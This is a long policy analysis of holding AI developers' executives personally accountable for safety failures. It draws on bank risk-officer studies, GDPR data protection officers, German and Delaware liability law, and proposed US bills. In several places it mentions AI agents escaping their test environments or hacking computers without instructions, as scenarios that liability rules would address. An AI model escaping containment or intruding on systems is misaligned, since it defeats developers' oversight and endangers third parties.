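An AI developer could appoint a chief risk officer with a small staff, no access to unreleased models and no power to delay a launch, yet describe the post in its framework in almost exactly the words the Code suggests. If the Commission then reduced the fine because of this commitment, naming a responsible person could weaken deterrence. A 25% discount on a $1.5 billion fine would cancel the benefit of raising the probability of a fine from 30% to 40%, because the expected fine would be $450 million in both cases.

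The argument has less force against the AI Act than against the American rules Krawiec had in mind. The Act does not guarantee a lower fine to companies that have the right posts, and the Commission can ask questions while a company is operating, when it is easier to find out whether a risk officer has any staff. Arlen and Kraakman are among those who defend lower fines for companies with compliance programmes, because a company that looks hard for violations raises its own chance of punishment and may need something in return. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations and may use compliance programmes to do it, but she objects to letting the existence of a programme decide how much the company owes.

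The safety frameworks that AI developers have published so far give regulators little to hold them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and covering governance as well as how companies identify, analyse and treat risks. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study found many commitments too vague to be much use for accountability. The scores cover only the documents, so a company with a thin framework might still run careful tests, but outsiders can't check its conduct against an unclear commitment.

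### Risk officers at American banks

Banks have had chief risk officers for decades, so researchers can check whether the banks that gave them more standing took fewer dangerous risks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed parent companies of US banks, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Using company filings for 1994 to 2009, they built an index with six components. Four cover whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer ranked as an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with experience in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. They weighted the components using principal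 component analysis, a statistical procedure that sets weights according to how the components vary together.

Their main outcome was tail risk, measured as a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. In the financial crisis years of 2007 and 2008, each additional standard deviation in a bank's pre-crisis index went with 10.64% lower tail risk. Banks with a higher index also had fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index went with tail risk that was 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the method. That is equivalent to an average loss of 4.1% to 4.4% on those worst days, instead of 4.7%. The improvement is modest, but worth having if the stronger risk management caused it.

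Stronger risk officers may not have caused banks to take fewer risks. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power, in which case forcing a reckless bank to promote its risk officer would achieve little. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it any faster than other banks. *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk* (2016) found that the same risk management index was significantly lower at banks with materialistic chief executives, which suggests that the chief executive helps decide how strong the risk officer will be.

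Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways to deal with this. One was to compare each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of a fixed culture but not of one that changes. Another was to predict each bank's later index from the average change in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. This assumes that what a bank's peers did after the Russian crisis affects its later risk only through its own risk management. The relationship held in both tests. However, banks of similar size often do similar business, so their peers' behaviour could be related to their risks in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations are important in practice and very difficult to separate.

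Even on the favourable reading, the title alone can explain little of the difference between the banks that did well in the crisis and those that did badly. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, as the study broadly defines one, compared with 40% in 1994. It is also unclear which part of the index a law should copy. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight had a statistically significant relationship with tail risk on its own.

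### When the law created the post

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 comes closer to testing a named duty, because it required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer who reported to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion needed only the committee.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to test whether a law requiring banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced their risk. It compared banks that had to make changes with banks that already met the requirements, before and after the change, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither comparison showed that a committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak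 evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it. Bank risk did fall after the law passed, but the new committees and officers do not seem to have caused the drop.

Few American banks have close to $50 billion in assets, so the study could have missed a small benefit. It also counted any executive with "risk" in their title as a chief risk officer, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether the officer had the right experience or really reported to the chief executive. But this broad count makes the study a fair test of Krawiec's worry about what happens when a company fills a post because the law requires it.

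American regulators could already fine bank officers, or ban them from the industry, for some kinds of misconduct. They had those powers over banks above and below the thresholds, so a lack of personal sanctions cannot easily explain the disappointing result. If naming a risk officer did little at banks, where personal sanctions were possible, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do more at an AI developer, where the AI Act provides no personal sanctions.

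A named risk officer might even do harm. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. According to a summary by the University of Toronto, the study covered the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer were much more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, but no more likely to use traditional ones such as futures.

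Pernell offers two explanations. Risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom and had started to present themselves as people who could raise profits for a given level of risk, so they took up their new posts with that aim. Other managers may have become less careful because someone senior was now looking after risk. Banks may also have appointed risk officers because they already planned to expand in derivatives, and large derivatives holdings do not necessarily lead to large losses. Still, Pernell's second explanation raises a plausible worry for AI developers. Engineers who know that a safety team will check the model may check it less carefully themselves, so giving a named person the duty could weaken the oversight it was supposed to strengthen.

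Who the officer reports to may matter more than whether the post exists. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid. The study found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but that having a risk committee made no difference.

### When people think better because they must explain themselves

Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether people make better judgments when they expect to have to justify them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that it depends on the circumstances. Accountability is most likely to make people careful and self-critical if they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know the views of the person questioning them.

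It also matters whether people answer for how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or only for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). A head of research, for example, might have to show that the team ran the right evaluations and followed up anything worrying, or might just lose a bonus if the model caused harm. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that experiments mostly favour process accountability. Participants who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better and were less inclined to stick with a failing project because of what they had already put into it. One proposed reason is that answering for outcomes causes stress that makes thinking more rigid, whereas people who answer for their methods know they will be safe if those methods are defensible.

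For systemic risk, it also makes sense to hold managers responsible for carelessness itself, because most careless releases of an AI model will not cause a disaster. If managers answered only for outcomes, careless ones would usually escape sanction and careful but unlucky ones would be blamed.

Most participants who answered for their methods faced nothing worse than an interview about them, so the results are probably the best evidence that a named duty can improve decisions without personal sanctions. However, Patil and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to real organisations. Participants in the laboratory had to think broadly because they usually did not know which methods the evaluators thought were good, whereas people at a company generally do know and can just follow the accepted procedure, even if it is poor. The experimenters may also have shown more respect to participants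 who answered for their methods, and that alone could have helped.

Experiments with known audiences give some support to these doubts. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model in which people who know their audience's views, and have not already committed themselves, take the easy course of adopting a position the audience will accept. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with working staff from advertising agencies, in which accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. A head of safety who reports only to a chief executive with a launch date in mind is in much the same position, and would probably think more independently if the questions came from a board committee or the AI Office.

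Accountability should probably still depend partly on outcomes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports an experiment in which forecasters who answered for both their methods and their results were more accurate than those who answered only for their methods, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their results. But forecasters learn fairly soon whether they were right, while a developer may wait years to find out whether its assessment of a catastrophic risk was accurate, or may never find out.

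### The data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires public bodies, and companies whose core activities include monitoring people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. If the organisation breaks the rules on personal data, it owes the fine, and the officer faces no personal penalty. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it complies and acts as the regulator's contact. Under Article 38, the officer reports to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing that job.

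This makes sense because the officer does not decide what the company does with personal data. An officer who advised against a breach should not be penalised for it, and one who fears dismissal will be less willing to give unwelcome advice. The same reasoning applies to a chief risk officer at an AI developer who only monitors risk. It does not apply to the head of research, who makes the decisions that create the risk and should not be protected from dismissal.

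The GDPR also uses corporate fines to keep the post from existing in name only. A company that fails to appoint an officer, withholds resources or interferes with the officer's independence can be fined up to EUR 10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act has no equivalent for the posts in Commitment 8.

Even so, the post does not always work as the law intends. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published the results of a joint investigation in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* lists the problems found, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. They include organisations that had not appointed an officer, too few resources, conflicts of interest and officers who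 did not report to management.

According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024), 25 national authorities took part in the investigation, and most of the data protection officers they questioned felt they had the necessary skills, clear tasks and the ability to act independently. Officers may overstate their independence, particularly to a regulator. The investigation examined the officers' position inside their organisations, so it cannot show whether companies with a strong officer break the law less often.

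### Which functions need personal sanctions

Naming a responsible person gives the regulator a contact and makes the company decide which team is responsible for containment. These benefits cost the company almost nothing, so it has little reason to resist them, and neither needs a personal sanction. A named duty can also lead to better records, but evidence of negligence is useful only if the regulator is prepared to act on it and the corporate fine is large enough for the company to notice.

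A risk officer's power to object depends mostly on whether the company can dismiss them for objecting. Threatening the officer with a fine would not help much if the chief executive can fire them for delaying a launch. Protection from dismissal, direct access to the board and a corporate fine for undermining the post all seem more useful, and the GDPR provides versions of all three. A personal sanction could still help indirectly. People who might be punished for a failure have good reason to refuse the job unless it comes with a budget and authority, so a company would find it harder to fill a post without them. But the company could also find somebody willing to take the risk for higher pay, or somebody convenient to blame.

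The case for personal sanctions is strongest where a named duty depends on the company to enforce it through pay and promotion. A company that expects to gain more from a breach than it will pay in fines has a reason to promote a careless head of research, and a clear job description will not change this. A founder can also hear the risk officer's objection, overrule it in writing and release the model. The Commission would then have excellent evidence of negligence, but in the example the company would be better off even after paying the maximum fine.

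## Can executives already be reached under existing law, and who pays in the end?

A founder who overrules the risk officer faces no penalty under the AI Act, but older laws may still apply. Some countries fine managers for poor supervision. Company law lets a company, or shareholders acting for it, claim damages from directors who neglect their duties. People who lie to investors or public authorities can often be prosecuted. Even when one of these laws applies, the company or an insurer may pay instead of the executive.

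### German fines for poor supervision

German law has an unusually direct way of holding managers liable for a company's breach. The Act on Regulatory Offences (OWiG) covers breaches that carry a fine but are not crimes. Many legal duties apply only to somebody with a particular status, such as an employer or the operator of a plant. Under section 9, if a company has that status, its directors can be liable for breaching the duty as if they had the status themselves. The same applies to people who run part of the business and to people the company has expressly told to perform its duties on their own responsibility. A document that puts the head of research in charge of model risk may therefore also expose that person to a fine, even if the company never intended it to.

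Section 130 applies to managers who broke no rule themselves but supervised badly. The authority must show that somebody in the business committed a punishable breach of the owner's duties, that the manager intentionally or negligently failed to supervise properly, and that proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much harder. It doesn't have to show that the manager knew about the breach or identify the employee who committed it, so it avoids much of the difficulty of proving who was at fault in a large team. If the underlying breach carries a fine, the maximum fine for the manager is generally the same.

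Section 30 then lets the authority fine the company for an offence by one of its leaders, including an offence under section 130. The two fines can be very different in size. For cartels, the maximum is EUR 1 million for an individual and 10% of worldwide turnover for a company. In a steel cartel case, which the Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss KZR 74/23* (2025) describes, the authority fined the company EUR 4.1 million and its chief executive EUR 126,000. (The Bundesgerichtshof is Germany's Federal Court of Justice.)

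Whether these sections cover a breach of the AI Act depends on who enforces the duty. Article 99 leaves penalties for most AI systems to the member states. If Germany treats a breach as a regulatory offence, sections 9 and 130 should apply unless its implementing law excludes them. A director's objection that the Act directs its penalties at operators would probably fail, because Article 99 leaves member states a good deal of freedom.

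Section 130 is harder to apply to the duties on systemic risk, because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce them. A German authority that fined a manager for failing to prevent a breach of Article 55 would in effect be enforcing Article 55. It is also debatable whether a fine that only the Commission can impose counts as a penalty under section 130. The OWiG normally covers only offences committed in Germany, while the leading frontier developers take most of their release decisions in the United States. Section 130 is therefore a remote threat to the head of a frontier developer, though a realistic one to somebody selling recruitment software in Munich.

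### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors owe them. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the board should have prevented this. Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, thought their claim was weak and approved a modest settlement. But it held that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings possible violations of the law to their attention.

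In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court turned the idea into what lawyers now call the Caremark test. Directors are liable if they:

- utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls; or
- set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, which left them unable to learn of problems.

In both cases the shareholder must also show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, so even gross negligence isn't enough.

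A few claims do get past this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) on the board's oversight of "mission-critical risk". Three people died after eating listeria-contaminated products from Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject, so the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. A plaintiff could easily argue that model safety is just as central to a frontier developer, particularly now that Article 55 has made it a legal duty.

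A developer that follows Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice would have a board committee overseeing systemic risk, which would make it almost safe under the first branch of the test. But a shareholder would have the start of a case under the second branch if the committee's minutes showed three warnings from the risk officer and no response to any of them.

In January 2023, the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company from day to day. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued its former head of human resources for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for problems and report them upwards, though usually only within their own area. A sufficiently serious warning about another area might also require an officer to speak up. Responsibility allocation also helps to define each officer's area. If a company's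 framework assigned containment to the head of security, that officer could hardly claim that an agent's escape from its test environment was somebody else's responsibility.

Within weeks, however, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. The claim against the officer then failed too, because the board's members faced no serious threat of liability and so could decide for themselves whether the company should sue.

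That rule defeats many oversight claims. The duty is owed to the company, so the claim and any damages belong to the company. Shareholders may sue on its behalf, but they must first ask the board to act or give specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge the matter fairly. They must do this before they can compel the other side to hand over evidence, although they can ask to inspect some company records. Regulators and people harmed by a model have no claim of this kind.

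Delaware courts are also reluctant to apply the duty of oversight to ordinary business risk. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages. A developer's board is therefore more exposed to liability if it ignores breaches of the AI Act than if it takes a severe risk that no law forbids.

Even a strong case needs a shareholder who wants to bring it. In the earlier example of a developer that skips its tests, the other shareholders gain $3.55 billion on average. Delaware law does not allow directors to break the law for profit, but it is hard to claim damages for a company that made money. Companies can also incorporate in a different state. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation, and a 2025 Texas law lets some companies block such suits by shareholders who own less than a minimum stake, which the company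 can set at up to 3% of the shares.

### False statements

Executives are most exposed to personal sanctions when they lie about safety. Under American securities law, an executive who knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about something important can owe damages and civil penalties, and deliberate fraud can lead to prison. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers abroad mostly completed them by hand. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a separate crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison.

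Neither rule requires anyone to be careful. An executive who releases an untested model breaks neither rule by staying silent about the testing, but may commit a crime by telling investors that the tests are complete. The rules may therefore make companies vaguer about safety, unless a law also requires them to publish specific facts.

A company can also be sued over its claims about safety. According to Blycha and colleagues, California filed a lawsuit on 16 November 2026 with the OpenAI Foundation, rather than an executive, as the lead defendant. The suit followed incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the necessary safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading.

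### Can a company recover its fine from a director?

The steel cartel case raised the question of whether a company can recover a fine from the executive involved, which could eventually affect AI developers. The chief executive had taken part in the cartel from 2002 to 2015. After paying its EUR 4.1 million fine, the company sued the executive for the whole amount, and its parent company claimed about EUR 1.1 million for investigation and legal costs.

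German company law makes directors compensate the company for losses they cause by breaching their duties. One of those duties is to keep the company within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. In a dispute over whether a director of a stock corporation took proper care, the director has to prove that they did. Read literally, these rules cover a fine, but the lower courts refused the claim. According to Friedl's *Zur Haftung von Geschäftsleitern für Schäden aus einer Kartellordnungswidrigkeit, insbesondere für Unternehmensgeldbußen*, the appeal court accepted that directors are in principle liable for cartel losses but made an exception for the corporate fine.

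The argument for an exception is that the fine is meant to come out of the company's own wealth. The law sets the maximum according to the company's turnover and has a separate, much lower scale for individuals. If a director has to reimburse the company and an insurer covers the director, the business that profited from the cartel may lose nothing.

Lawyers who support letting the company recover the fine from its directors argue that the fine has served its purpose once the company has paid it, and that company law should decide who bears the loss afterwards. Directors control how the company behaves, so the prospect of a claim against them gives them a reason to obey the law. These lawyers accept that the company could not reclaim any part of the fine that only takes away its illegal profit, and that it would have to deduct what it gained from the breach.

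The Bundesgerichtshof doubted that German law alone contains an exception. Parliament had amended the rules on cartel fines many times without adding one, whereas Austria expressly bans recovery in its law on corporate offences. The court also thought the company would often bear part of the fine even if it could seek recovery, since insurance policies have limits and directors have limited means. It saw recovery as a useful way to discipline managers, because national authorities do not always fine the individual and the European Commission cannot do so in cartel cases.

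However, cartel fines also enforce EU law, which requires them to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The EU Court of Justice had already found in 2009 that a fine could lose much of its effect if the company could deduct it from its taxable profits. In February 2025 the German court therefore asked whether Article 101 of the EU treaty, the ban on cartels, prevents a company from recovering its fine. (That article has nothing to do with Article 101 of the AI Act.)

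The question was still open when the EU Court heard the case on 17 June 2026. Comte (2026) reports in *Execs' own liability for corporate antitrust offenses occupies top EU court* that the Commission and the German government wanted liability to stay with the company, for fear that companies would otherwise escape their fines. In *German Highest Civil Court Refers Question of D&O Liability*, Cleary Gottlieb sees the tax ruling as a sign that the Court may agree with them.

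If the Court forbids companies from recovering fines from their directors, its ruling will strictly apply only to cartel fines. But fines under the AI Act must also be effective and dissuasive, so a director whose company had paid one would have a strong argument for the same protection. If that argument succeeded, shareholders would bear the fine, and the director would be liable at most for other losses, such as the cost of the investigation.

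If the Court allows recovery, national company law will decide whether companies can recover fines from their directors. In Germany, directors could then face claims for their company's AI fines, even though the AI Act provides no personal sanction for them. Kersting (2025), in *Organregress für (Kartell-)Bußgelder*, thinks the case for recovery is strongest where the Commission cannot fine managers, as under Article 101 of the AI Act. Kersting also cites the EU's NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity, which requires member states to ensure that managers can be liable for their organisation's breaches, so EU law evidently has no general bar on making managers pay.

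German courts may let companies recover fines from executives in other fields before the EU Court answers. Heuking's *Recourse against managing directors for fines* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court held board members liable for corporate fines under capital market law.

For AI, the deduction for gains could matter more than the Court's answer. The developer in the earlier example gains $4 billion from its breach and pays at most $1.5 billion, so it has no net loss to recover. If it had gained only $200 million, it could in theory claim up to $1.3 billion. Directors would therefore be most exposed to recovery when the breach lost the company money, and hardly exposed when the fine was too small to deter it. The claim would also depend on the law of the developer's place of incorporation, which is an American state for most of the largest developers.

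A director could rarely pay such a sum in any case. Volkswagen agreed to accept EUR 4.1 million from Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, over the diesel emissions scandal. This is less than 1.5% of the loss attributed to him, which Autohaus' *Dieselskandal* puts at around EUR 300 million. A court has since found the shareholders' approval of the settlement invalid, so the final amount may change. The Commission's fear that companies will escape their fines is realistic for a fine of EUR 4 million, but not for one of EUR 1 billion.

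### When the company or an insurer pays for the executive

Delaware gives companies wide freedom to indemnify their directors and employees, which means paying their legal costs or penalties. A company may cover an executive's costs, damages and fines in a case brought by an outsider if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. The decision often falls to directors who are not involved in the case but may be the executive's colleagues.

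Delaware does not let a company cover its directors' damages in a suit brought on the company's behalf, since the company would be paying itself. Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O insurance) covers these damages instead. After two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, shareholders brought an oversight claim that survived a motion to dismiss. The directors settled it for $237.5 million in 2021, and insurers paid. Directors may therefore lose only time and reputation even when an oversight claim succeeds.

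California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their job or following instructions. This applies even to unlawful instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. If a future law fined individual engineers for skipping tests, their employers might have to reimburse many of them.

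Other rules limit these payments:

- The American law on foreign bribery forbids a company to pay an employee's fine under that law.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, often makes people who settle with it promise not to accept reimbursement for their penalties.
- Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff, and forbids insurance against them.
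- German stock corporations that insure a board member must leave the member a deductible of at least 10% of the loss, which they may cap at one and a half times the member's fixed annual pay.

Because the German deductible is capped, a board member with a fixed salary of EUR 1 million who caused a loss of EUR 1.5 billion might have to pay only EUR 1.5 million, or 0.1% of the loss, if the insurance was large enough. Many directors also buy a separate policy to cover the deductible. But insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing. The steel executive's policy had a limit of EUR 25 million but did not cover knowing breaches of duty or personal fines.

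### When should the law allow indemnification?

Mullin and Snyder examined this question in *Should Firms Be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?* (2010). The two earlier deterrence examples suggest that the answer depends on whether the company itself wants to prevent the breach.

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the threat of a personal fine persuades the employee to take care. If the company promised to reimburse the fine, the employee would become careless again and the company would have to pay for the extra accidents. The company therefore has no reason to make the promise, and a ban on indemnification would add little.

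By contrast, the developer that gains $4 billion from an early release would willingly promise to reimburse its managers' fines. For a hundred managers fined $1 million each, with a 30% chance of punishment, the promise would cost about $30 million on average. A ban on reimbursement has some value here. The company could still raise bonuses in advance, but a manager who dislikes risk would want more than the average cost of the fine, and might refuse altogether if the sanction were prison or a ban from office.

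A ban on reimbursing personal fines would make careful staff pay when a court or regulator penalises them by mistake. The company often knows better than a court how careful someone was, but its judgment can be trusted only if it wanted them to be careful in the first place. A reasonable compromise would let companies pay for an executive's legal defence, so that innocent people are not forced to settle, but forbid them to pay the penalty after a finding of deliberate or reckless misconduct. The case for banning reimbursement of all personal fines is stronger where the corporate fine is far below what the company gained from the misconduct.

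| Route | Who acts | What they must prove | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 130 OWiG | German authority | A breach that proper supervision would have prevented or made much harder, and a manager's intent or negligence | The manager, unless the company reimburses the fine |
| Caremark claim | Shareholders on the company's behalf | Directors or officers knowingly failed in their duty of oversight, and the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue | Usually the insurer |
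| Misleading investors | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission or prosecutors | An important false statement, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Often the company or insurer for damages; often the individual for penalties |
| Lying to a US federal agency | Federal prosecutors | A knowing and material falsehood | The individual, who may go to prison |
| Recovery of a corporate fine in Germany | The company | A breach of duty and a net loss; a director of a stock corporation must disprove carelessness | The director or insurer up to their limits, and the company for the rest; for cartel fines, the EU Court may forbid recovery |

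## Which personal sanctions have been proposed for AI executives?

Existing law mostly applies to executives who lie about safety or knowingly ignore it, and even then someone else often pays. Since 2024, lawmakers in California and Washington have proposed penalties for individuals in the AI industry, and the European Parliament has suggested similar penalties for individuals at online platforms. As of early December 2026, none had become law.

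The proposals differ most in what a prosecutor would have to prove about the defendant's state of mind. In American criminal law, a person usually acts *willfully* if they know their conduct is unlawful, and *recklessly* if they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway without good reason. A person is *negligent* if they should have noticed the risk, whether or not they did. A law that punishes recklessness can apply to many more executives than one that punishes only willful breaches, but a conviction will depend more on a jury's opinion of which risks were reasonable.

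### A signature on the compliance statement

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol and follow it. Early versions required the chief technology officer or somebody more senior to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. In California, perjury means deliberately stating something one knows to be false, and it carries a sentence of up to four years in prison.

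This threat covered only lying about safety, not carelessness. An officer who honestly believed a false statement would not have committed perjury, and neither would one who admitted in writing that the company had skipped its tests. The clause would probably have mainly affected the company, because an executive who had to choose between admitting a breach and committing perjury would often have admitted it, and the state would then have known about the breach.

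The start-up investor Y Combinator warned in June 2024 that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their software. Wiener called this false because failing to predict misuse is not perjury. In August, he amended the bill anyway, replacing the criminal penalty with civil penalties.

In the final version, the officer still had to sign an annual statement describing how they had verified compliance and which materials they had reviewed. An officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or lie. But the duties and penalties applied to the developer, so the officer would have owed nothing. For a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million if that cost was $1 billion.

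Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risk of their uses. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, forbids developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk but does not require an officer to certify anything.

### Twenty years in prison for building superintelligence

The harshest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the act would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most cognitive tasks and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations,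 roughly the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would penalize any person or entity that tries to violate or get around its pause or ban. A person could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

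The bill would affect many people who never set out to build superintelligence. According to Del Schlangen's critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a head of research who ignored strong signs that a model had such a trait could go to prison for continuing to train it. An investor who knowingly took the same risk by funding the model might also go to prison.

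A long enough prison sentence could deter the founder in the earlier example, who expected to gain $71 million. If the founder considered the likely sentence as bad as losing $1 billion, a 7% chance of receiving it would be enough to deter them. But judges often sentence well below the maximum. If the likely sentence were only as bad as losing $100 million, the chance would have to be 71%. That would be hard to achieve, because prosecutors have to prove recklessness beyond reasonable doubt.

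Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Reason reports that he called it an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might even attract Republican support.

### Prison for defying an emergency order

The first version of the FRONTIER Act would reserve prison for people who defy a specific government order. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill in July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

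The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, this is a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

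After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Each order would have to identify the models, describe the dangerous activity and state the restrictions.

Anyone who willfully violated an order, or willfully directed, induced or procured a violation, could face up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. A chief executive who knew about an order and told engineers to continue a training run would therefore be guilty even without working on the model personally, though an engineer who had never heard of the order would probably be innocent.

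The bill also sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The penalty applies to the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the forbidden work. An executive who did so could owe as much per day as the company, unless the courts accepted the argument that employees act as the company and so cannot act in concert with it.

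In the earlier example, a personal sanction had to be worth $237 million to deter the founder. A penalty of $10 million a day would reach that amount in 24 days. The company would owe at most $450 million for a single violation lasting all 45 days of a provisional order, far less than the $4 billion it gained in the example. The daily penalty would therefore put much more pressure on the founder than on the company.

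The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce an emergency order, and the court would have to issue an injunction or similar order if shown an actual or imminent violation. Judges can already jail people who defy injunctions, so the bill's own criminal penalty would matter most in the first few days, before a court had acted.

It would also not apply to the founder's original decision to release an untested model, because no official would yet have issued an order. For breaches of the bill's ordinary duties on safety frameworks, audits and reporting, the developer would owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A single violation lasting 180 days would cost up to $180 million. A 30% chance of paying that maximum amounts to an expected fine of $54 million, or just over 1% of the gain.

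The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. The verifier's lead partner, or an equivalent official, would sign an opinion on whether the developer's corrective actions were adequate. SB 1047, by contrast, required a signature from the developer's own management.

### The other bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Such a bill could fill a gap in the main federal hacking law, which generally punishes people who intentionally break into a computer. When an agent does this without instructions, its developer may not have intended the break-in.

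The effect on executives would depend partly on the state of mind prosecutors had to prove. If they had to prove that the developer intended the intrusion, most of the gap would remain. If negligence were enough, a developer could be convicted after an agent escaped from a test environment that staff believed was secure. The effect would also depend on who counts as a developer. Most developers are companies, which cannot go to prison, so a conviction would normally lead to a corporate fine unless the offence also covered the managers responsible.

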